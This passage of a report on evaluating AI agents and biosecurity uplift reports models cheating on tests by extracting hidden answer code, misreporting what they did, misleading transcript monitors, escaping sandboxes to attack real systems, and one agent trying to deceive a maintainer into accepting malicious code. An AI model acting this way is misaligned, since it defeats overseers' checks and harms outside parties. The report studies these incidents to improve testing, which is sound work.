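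If the model scores 97% and contamination is unlikely, the official can no longer use this test to argue that the model lacks the ability. The official would need harder questions than this test contains to find the limit of that ability. Finding out what the model can do over many steps, or what a person can do with its help, would take a different kind of test. For example, this score does not show whether a novice could grow a pathogen with the model's help.

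## What tests of AI agents show

A model may score 97% on written questions about failed laboratory procedures and still be unable to carry out a long task in which it must choose each step and notice when an earlier one went wrong. Agent evaluations test this ability directly by letting the model run code, send messages or change records until it reaches its goal or runs out of time.

Suppose the health service wants its chatbot to book appointments as well as give advice. A test of this booking agent has six parts, and a mistake in any of them can distort the result.

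| Part | In the booking test | What could distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find an appointment within two days for a patient with a worsening cough | The invented calendar has no free slot, so the task is impossible |
| Tools | Search the calendar, read the patient's record, make a booking | A tool lacks a function that the real system has |
| Scaffold (the program that runs the model) | Passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results | It drops an early message from a long conversation |
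| Sandbox (a sealed environment) | A copy of the booking system with invented patients | The copy is tidier than the real records |
| Budget | 50 steps, or $2 of computing | The agent runs out just before it finishes |
| Scorer | A program that checks the calendar afterwards | It accepts a booking for the wrong patient |

The score measures all six parts together. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent can use changes both its measured ability and how fast the best models seem to improve. If a low cap stops a newer agent while it is still working, but an older agent gave up long before reaching the cap, the two look more alike than they are.

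The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science left agents out of its July guide because they raise further questions about reliability, scaffolds and sandboxes.

### Success once and success every time

Five attempts at each test question already showed a gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time, and the gap widens with more attempts. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of eight independent attempts, it has about a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.3⁸) but only about a 6% chance of succeeding every time (0.7⁸). An intruder may need only one success, as long as the failed attempts use few resources and alert nobody, but an agent booking appointments for eight patients needs to succeed for all of them.

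Both figures assume that the agent is equally likely to fail on every task. A single run of each task cannot distinguish such an agent from one that completes the same 70% of tasks every time and fails the rest.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore ran every task five times. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and file handling, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They measure consistency by taking the share p of successful runs on each task and averaging

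(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. The result is 0 if the agent succeeds on half the runs of every task, and 1 if it always gets the same outcome. With many runs per task, the agent with a 70% chance on every task would score 0.16, and the one that always completes the same 70% would score 1. Five runs give a slightly flattering figure, since an agent that succeeds at random half the time would still score 0.2 on average. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

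Consistency was low for all the models, even with the usual source of randomness switched off where the settings allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

They also measured three other aspects of reliability:

- Robustness: the agents coped well when tools failed or data formats changed, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions.
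- Predictability: newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at telling which tasks they had got wrong.
- Safety: the newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation in customer service was a wrong charge or refund.

Over the two years of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, so a better scaffold might have changed these results.

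Safety does not count towards the overall score, because an average can hide rare disasters. The safety score can hide them too, because it is 1 minus the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity. An agent that commits the most severe violation in 2% of tasks scores 0.98, and so does one that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, in 8%. The health service would not consider these agents equally safe if the first deleted medical records and the second sent reminders twice. It would need to see frequency and severity separately, as the study reports them.

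How reliable an agent has to be also depends on whether someone checks its work. An agent that gets 90% of bookings right may save time if a receptionist approves each one. Without that check, one patient in ten will have a wrong booking, which they may discover only on arrival.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek points out in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) that this is not how long the agent can keep running. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

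METR fits the S-shaped curve from item response theory to the results, using the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

P(success) = σ(a(log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, a is the steepness of the curve, and H is the time horizon. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half. Each doubling of t is an equal step along the curve and lowers the chance of success.

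As an invented example, suppose that H is 8 hours and a is 0.6. The agent would then complete 99% of tasks that take just under two and a half minutes, 86% of one-hour tasks, and 80% of tasks that take about 1.6 hours. So an agent with a time horizon of a full working day might be dependable only for very short jobs. The 99% figure is rough because it depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the data.

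METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended on how it scored cheating. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold.

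| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate far beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR needs long tasks to locate the middle of the curve, but discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of them. Short tasks that the model nearly always completes show only that the middle is at a longer task length. METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes.

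Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if no shortcut had existed. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. A firm that wants working software should count cheating as failure. An official concerned about hacking should look at the cheating itself, because extracting hidden code is a skill relevant to hacking. Hours of ordinary programming are a poor unit for measuring that skill.

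METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. That conclusion is reasonable, but the time horizon provides little support for it.

### Reading the transcripts

METR could produce three estimates only because it had looked at how the model reached its answers. A transcript records everything an agent wrote and did during a run, and it can reveal misleading passes and failures. An agent may have passed by finding the answer key, or failed because a website required proof that it was human.

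The international network's members practised this kind of checking in a joint exercise on agents, led by the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and aimed to improve test methods rather than rank models. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) warns that agents can create new risks if testers check only the final answer. For instance, a booking agent that read three other patients' records before making the right appointment would still get full marks in an automated test that checked only the calendar.

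AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating in the institute's cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted the models to do so. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs and has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the difference between it and GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% may be due to chance. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a great deal.

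As far as the institute knows, none of these attempts to cheat inflated its published results. The institute found them by having another language model read the transcripts, and this monitor may have missed some. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

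An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor that relies on it. Anthropic ran such monitors on transcripts of serious incidents from its own tests. The monitors missed the worst incident because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and they accepted this claim. The sample that people check should therefore include transcripts that the monitor has passed.

### One long task

Testers can average an agent's results over hundreds of short tasks, but some questions, such as whether an agent can get through a whole company network, need a single long task. AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges for this purpose. In April 2026, it tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. Its newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in, according to Infosecurity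 Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts, reported earlier, were on Zero Energy. Mathur adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and that an infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate on this network is probably above about 78%. At that rate, 12 successes out of 12 would happen only 5% of the time. But all the attempts were on the same network, and more runs on it would not show how the model does on others. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network was small, had no real users and lacked the cloud services that most organisations depend on. It also had no security team to respond. The British cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, warned against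 treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe tests that usually take place outside simulations. In an open-world evaluation, an agent typically works on one long, messy task with real services, and researchers study the transcript closely. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was easy, and they were mainly interested in how the agent handled the certificates, forms, privacy policy and review.

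The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes for $25. Apple approved it ten days later. Checking on the review in the meantime cost about $975, although the agent cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour without being asked. People stepped in five times, mostly because Apple's rules required it. Only one intervention was due to a weakness of the agent, which had lost track of where to find its login details.

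The published app had a sound switch that did nothing. The transcript showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. A scorer that checked only whether the app was in the store would have missed both problems.

One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. This would be a serious weakness if a firm wanted to rely on the agent, but it matters less for an app store worried about spam. The set-up took about eight hours of human work, and a spammer could reuse it for every later submission. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests are hard to repeat and cannot be used to rank models, and recommend that testers publish their costs, interventions and transcripts.

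### When a test reaches real systems

Apple's reviewers, who did not build the test, dealt with what the agent submitted. In July 2026, several other tests affected outsiders much more seriously. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts how agents escaped an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents that month, and AISI discovered one of its own.

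| Tester | Internet access the tester intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Agents broke out of the test and into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | None | A misconfiguration left access open, and models got into real organisations' systems |
| AISI | Open access | Agents targeted real people and organisations |

Anthropic now counts four incidents across seven runs of tests built by the same outside partner. It had told the models they had no internet access. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped when it realised it was attacking a real system, though it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points.

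Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of test runs, including the one that contained the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It now attributes them partly to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuing a task. When it altered the record of the most serious incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

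AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused it. The institute found no real-world harm as a result of the actions.

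Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. An agent that can change things outside its test can affect later tests. In this case, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the result does not mean that each run with Mythos 5 had an independent 21% chance of going wrong.

The maintainer did not know that he was part of a test, and any harm to his project would have been real, even though, as AISI says, its settings do not reflect how developers release these models to the public. An agent test connected to real systems is itself a deployment and needs its own assurance, because deployment assurance is about acceptable risk to the people an application affects. Testers may need to switch off the filters to measure an agent's full ability, but this removes a protection that ordinary products have, so the test needs better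 containment than a product does.

A hazard analysis of such a test would start with the agent acting on a system outside the exercise. The July incidents show at least three ways this can happen, and no single fix would prevent them all. Correct network settings might have prevented the Anthropic incidents, but AISI's network was open on purpose. Telling the agent exactly which systems it may attack would help, but it would not stop an agent that misreads or ignores the instruction. Monitoring has to detect such behaviour while the test is running. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

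AISI also had a warning in an earlier case, which it described publicly on 21 July, four days before the behaviour began. A model had tried to get into the institute's test systems after a mistake made its task impossible. The institute admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It is adding live monitoring, checking that tasks can be solved by permitted means, and requiring a specific reason for internet access.

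Isolating a test may make it less realistic and understate what an attacker could do, which is the argument against tighter controls. The Zero Energy results suggest that this effect can be small, since both Astra models succeeded even though AISI ran the test with the internet off. An app-publishing test has to reach the real App Store, so the testers have to limit what the agent can do. In that test, Apple's rules required a person to approve the public release and the researchers checked progress daily, but the false phone number still reached Apple.

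### What an agent does without being asked

A simulation lets testers count unauthorised actions without putting anyone at risk. AISI built one to see whether OpenAI's models would attack software outside the scope of a security test, and ran it with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks turned off. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%.

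The 29.2% measures propensity, because the attack was outside the task and the model could have left it alone. But completing an attack also takes ability, so the zero for GPT-5.5 could mean that it did not try or that it tried and failed. Counting attempts separately from completed attacks would help show which.

Astra often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, so unclear instructions cannot explain all of the behaviour. Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of the result.

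OpenAI reported that in its own tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This could be true even if Astra broke more rules than Sol in one particular kind of situation. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Anthropic also built a simulation, using a task that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The 30% figure and Astra's 29.2% come from different scenarios, so they cannot be used to rank the companies' models.

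The health service could use the same design to test its booking agent. It could fill the invented calendar, ask for an urgent appointment, and count how often the agent cancels another patient's booking to make room. An ordinary test would not reveal this behaviour, because the agent has no reason to cancel a booking when the calendar has free slots.

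## Whether a model's ability becomes a person's ability

An agent test shows what a model can do through software. Growing a pathogen also takes a person in a laboratory, who has to ask the model the right questions, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the steps by hand. A biosecurity official therefore needs a human uplift trial, which measures how much further an unskilled person gets with the model than without it.

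### How an uplift trial works

Suppose a team recruits 200 people who have never worked in a laboratory and randomly assigns each to one of two groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use the model. If people chose their own group, those who picked the model might be keener or better with computers. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly, so a gap between the groups' results is due either to the model or to chance.

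The comparison group gets the internet because a real attacker would have it too. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as what a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. It also proposes a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. Without this condition, nobody can tell whether the people contributed anything or only passed on the model's answers.

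The team decides in advance what counts as success, preferably something an instrument can measure. Participants will know whether they have access to AI, since there is no placebo for it, but the people who score their work should not know. This practice, called blinding, stops the scorers' expectations from affecting the results.

If H is the success rate without AI and A the success rate with it, the effect is either a ratio or a difference:

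U = A / H and D = A − H

Both the ratio and the difference between success rates with and without AI are useful. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 20% to 60% both give a ratio of 3, but among 1,000 people who try, the first adds 20 successes and the second adds 400. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made an impossible task possible, but in a small trial it can easily be luck. If 5% of novices could succeed unaided, a group of ten would all fail without AI about 60% of the time.

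The first trials tested only written plans. In a 2024 RAND study, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model from 2023 and some with only the internet, and their plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial of this type by Amazon, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The plans written with AI sometimes earned expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the trial confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks, so an impressive plan is weak evidence of uplift.

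Gupta and colleagues also studied improving a plan separately from writing one, by letting some participants revise their own plans with the model on a second day. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the extra day may account for part of any gain.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research group Active Site ran in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Each worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

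The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Everyone had taken a four-hour course on using language models before the assignment.

The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed them across groups, so the staff who tested them could not tell who had used AI. The main outcome, which the team had registered before the trial began, was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

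| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. The result for growing cells looks more favourable to AI, and the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The p-values in the table come from one-sided tests, which measure only how often chance alone would favour the AI group by at least this much. The lower p-value also excludes people who dropped out or missed sessions. AI may have affected who stayed, which would make the remaining groups less comparable.

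### Nine completions

Only nine people finished the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had finished them, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The interval is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. The interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 9 percentage points lower with AI to about 6 points higher.

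Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 people. Outside experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than expected, which reduced the trial's power (its chance of detecting a real effect).

After the trial, the team calculated its chance of detecting changes in the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

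The trial is more informative about very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase, and test whether the result rules it out. Here a fivefold increase would have meant about 25 completions in the AI group. The upper limit of 2.62 excludes that, but not a doubling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise concludes, with "some confidence", that there was no large effect.

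Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success 1.42 times as likely on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks combined, the model gave a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79, because it also uses data from other tasks in which the AI group did better. Using data from other tasks is sensible if AI helps to a similar degree on every task. But the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so a new trial would have to confirm the estimate.

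The team also tracked how far people got. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps monitored. These 21 results aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. A second statistical model estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. The official should take this seriously, because an attacker may have more than eight weeks.

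### Novices at a computer

In the same month, a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reported a much larger effect on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

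That number seems to be an odds ratio, since its 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is labelled as one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with AI were roughly three and a half times as accurate, which is still a large effect. On a test about human pathogens, for instance, novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without it.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to experts.

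The models often scored higher alone than novices did using AI. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49% and novices using AI scored 25%. Vaccaro and colleagues measure this with a synergy ratio, which divides the score of people with AI by the higher of two scores, people alone or AI alone. The ratio here is about 0.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices using AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, a ratio of 1.3.

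The study has several weaknesses:

- Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did all the written and multiple-choice tasks. They alternated between working with and without AI and were not randomly assigned, and ten people say little about novices in general.
- Another 47 people, with scientific training and programming experience, did the coding tasks, typically one each.
- Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better at prompting than an ordinary novice.
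- A few found benchmark questions online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one benchmark and asked participants not to look at the answers to another.

AI made no clear difference on one benchmark, where participants had to design a complex virology experiment. Both groups received the key published paper, and the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving both groups the paper removed most of the AI group's advantage, because novices no longer had to find the right source. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which makes the result harder to trust.

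### How both results can hold

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies, suggests that AI may help novices far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This is plausible, but comparing the two ratios exaggerates the difference. More than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, so even a perfect AI could have raised that rate by a factor of at most 1.8. Novices without AI answered only about 5% of the benchmark questions correctly, so their score could have risen by up to twentyfold.

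The internet alone was also more useful in the laboratory than on benchmark questions. Growing cells is a common procedure, and participants could watch videos of it. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which is harder to explain in text. Videos are less likely to answer benchmark questions that experts wrote to be difficult.

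Novices also did not get all the help the models could have given. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have revealed a problem they could not describe. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Benchmark questions are precise and written in expert language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask next or recognise a wrong answer.

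The models gave bad advice too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's chats and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before doing any work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

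Twelve people succeeded at the task, which is 21% of the original 56 but 41% of the 29 who chose correctly. Lack of manual skill was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than it first seemed. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab.

This matters for predicting the effect of newer models, because a developer can correct a model's bad advice more easily than it can give a novice practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and answer poorly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift, but this remains a prediction until someone tests the newer models with novices in a laboratory.

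### Measuring an effect or describing it

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed all three days of work. If the AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group about one time in four. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, and a laboratory test confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without.

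Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record each mistake and how the person reacted to it. When they tried an earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, for example, it often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. A developer could learn more from these records than from a success rate, because they show where the model's help fails and where a safeguard might stop an attacker.

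However, the official cannot tell from observation alone how large the effect is. The experts at Los Alamos also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The experts' rule of thumb, for an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, is to test at least 100 people with AI to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would include at least one such success only 63% of the time.

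*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) instead adapts standards from medicine, economics and other fields. Its 33 guidelines are based on five principles. Four concern whether the outcome measures the right thing, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the finding applies elsewhere and whether the statistics are sound. The fifth is that researchers should be open enough for others to check their work.

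Some of the guidelines deal with problems specific to AI. For example, researchers should watch for people in the comparison group who secretly use AI. In the Active Site trial, four people in that group admitted to using it occasionally, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Researchers should also keep the same model versions throughout. Active Site instead added new models as companies released them, which was more realistic but makes it harder to tell which models the result applies to.

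The guidelines recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false findings in a young field set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a real danger, so they keep the usual 0.05 and ask for at least 95% power. A trial could satisfy both by recruiting about 50% more people than Vaccaro and colleagues would need. If it can't recruit that many, the choice between the two standards should depend on the decision the trial will inform. A journal can wait for stronger evidence before accepting that AI helps novices, but a developer about to publish a model's weights should respond to a weaker sign of danger. In either case, readers need the size of the effect and its confidence interval more than they need to know whether it was statistically significant.

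Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves trials. The guidelines also do not replace what Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, since researchers can also record mistakes in a large randomised trial. Other researchers could later find the bad advice because Active Site kept the chats and notebooks.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. It is written for benchmarks, with only preliminary guidance on uplift trials in an appendix, but much of it applies to trials too. For example, developers should name the safeguards that were active, describe the people used for comparison, and state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability and whether they decided this beforehand. Where publishing the details would be risky, McCaslin and colleagues want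 an independent body to see them and vouch for them.

A report could meet every item on the checklist and still describe a poor trial, since STREAM rates only the reporting. But the item about ruling an ability in or out would fill a gap, because researchers do not agree on how much uplift for novices is too much, and developers' capability thresholds rarely give a number.

### Safe tasks and real attacks

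Harmless tasks used in place of dangerous ones still need precautions. The Los Alamos group wanted a task in which even a likely mistake could not create a hazard, with someone watching at all times. Active Site gave safety training, obtained consent and had an ethics board approve the protocol. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security also considered whether publishing the results was too risky. Two funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on the advisory board. AI developers were therefore represented on it, although Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

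Making a trial safe also makes it less like a real attack. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. AI might or might not help a real attacker with the parts left out. On the other hand, participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for advice, and they had 156 hours, far fewer than a determined attacker could spend.

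Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing how well results on a harmless task predict results on similar tasks. They suggest accepting the harmless task as a stand-in if its results explain more than 25% of the variation in the others. That is a low bar, since up to three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. Nobody can check whether results on the harmless task also predict results in a real attack.

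Risk also does not rise in proportion to uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. After they saw Active Site's results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. These forecasts are judgements, and the same forecasters had greatly overestimated how many novices would finish.

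### Results that arrive late

METR (2026) puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Four people worked on it for more than a year. Major biology benchmarks cost similar amounts. LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, and the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million. But developers can run a finished benchmark on each new model for much less, while a new trial needs new participants and more laboratory time.

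The trial ended in August 2025, and companies had released newer models by the time its results appeared in February 2026. People are also getting better at using AI. The comparison group is becoming harder to define too, because search engines now put AI answers at the top of their results. Both studies had to block or avoid those answers, so their comparison groups used the internet in a way that fewer and fewer people do.

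Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating the uplift of a new model from its benchmark scores and saving trials for spot checks and worrying cases. They would fit a regression, in which each benchmark gets a weight:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here U is the uplift and each B is a benchmark score. Estimating the weights for five benchmarks would take well over five comparable trials with different models, and far fewer have been run in real laboratories. Benchmark scores may also predict uplift poorly, since mid-2025 models scored well on biology benchmarks without giving novices a clear advantage in laboratory work. Romero-Severson and colleagues would instead run one or more large trials, find out where people need help, and build benchmarks from those tasks. These benchmarks would probably predict uplift better, because the questions would come from what novices struggle with.

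The newest evidence comes from smaller studies in which participants write plans instead of doing laboratory work. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), novices used either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The plans written with Beam scored lower. This suggests that releasing Beam would add little to what a novice could already get from Kimi K3, though the sample was small. It does not show how much either model helps compared with the internet alone. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models, but no completed laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to be public.

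## What red-teaming can and cannot establish

Active Site's novices used models with the safety classifiers switched off. A real attacker would usually have to get past such safeguards first, and one purpose of red-teaming is to find out how hard that is. Red-teaming comes from cybersecurity, where a red team attacks an organisation's systems with its consent to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

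### Three activities with one name

In AI, the word covers three kinds of work that inform different decisions.

| | Probing for dangerous ability | Attacking safeguards | Looking for harmful failures of an application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Subject experts, such as biologists | People skilled at getting round refusals and filters | A mixed team, including people who know the users |
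| What they get | A model that rarely refuses | The model with its protections on | The finished application, ideally with details of its design |
| What counts as a finding | Help with a step that would otherwise stop an attacker | Forbidden help despite the protections | Any answer or action that could harm someone |
| Which decision it serves | How strong the protections must be | Whether the protections are strong enough for release | What to repair before launch, and whether to launch |

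To find out what a model can do, experts at the AI Security Institute either work through the steps of a fixed scenario, such as a particular crime, or give the model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. These methods show a model's abilities in more depth than an automated test, but they take so much staff time that the institute usually tests each scenario only once.

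None of these activities can replace another. A team that gets past the filters and receives a useless answer has found a weak safeguard but no dangerous ability. Neither that team nor the subject experts would notice that the chatbot for patients tells a man with chest pain to rest.

### Attacking a model and attacking a product

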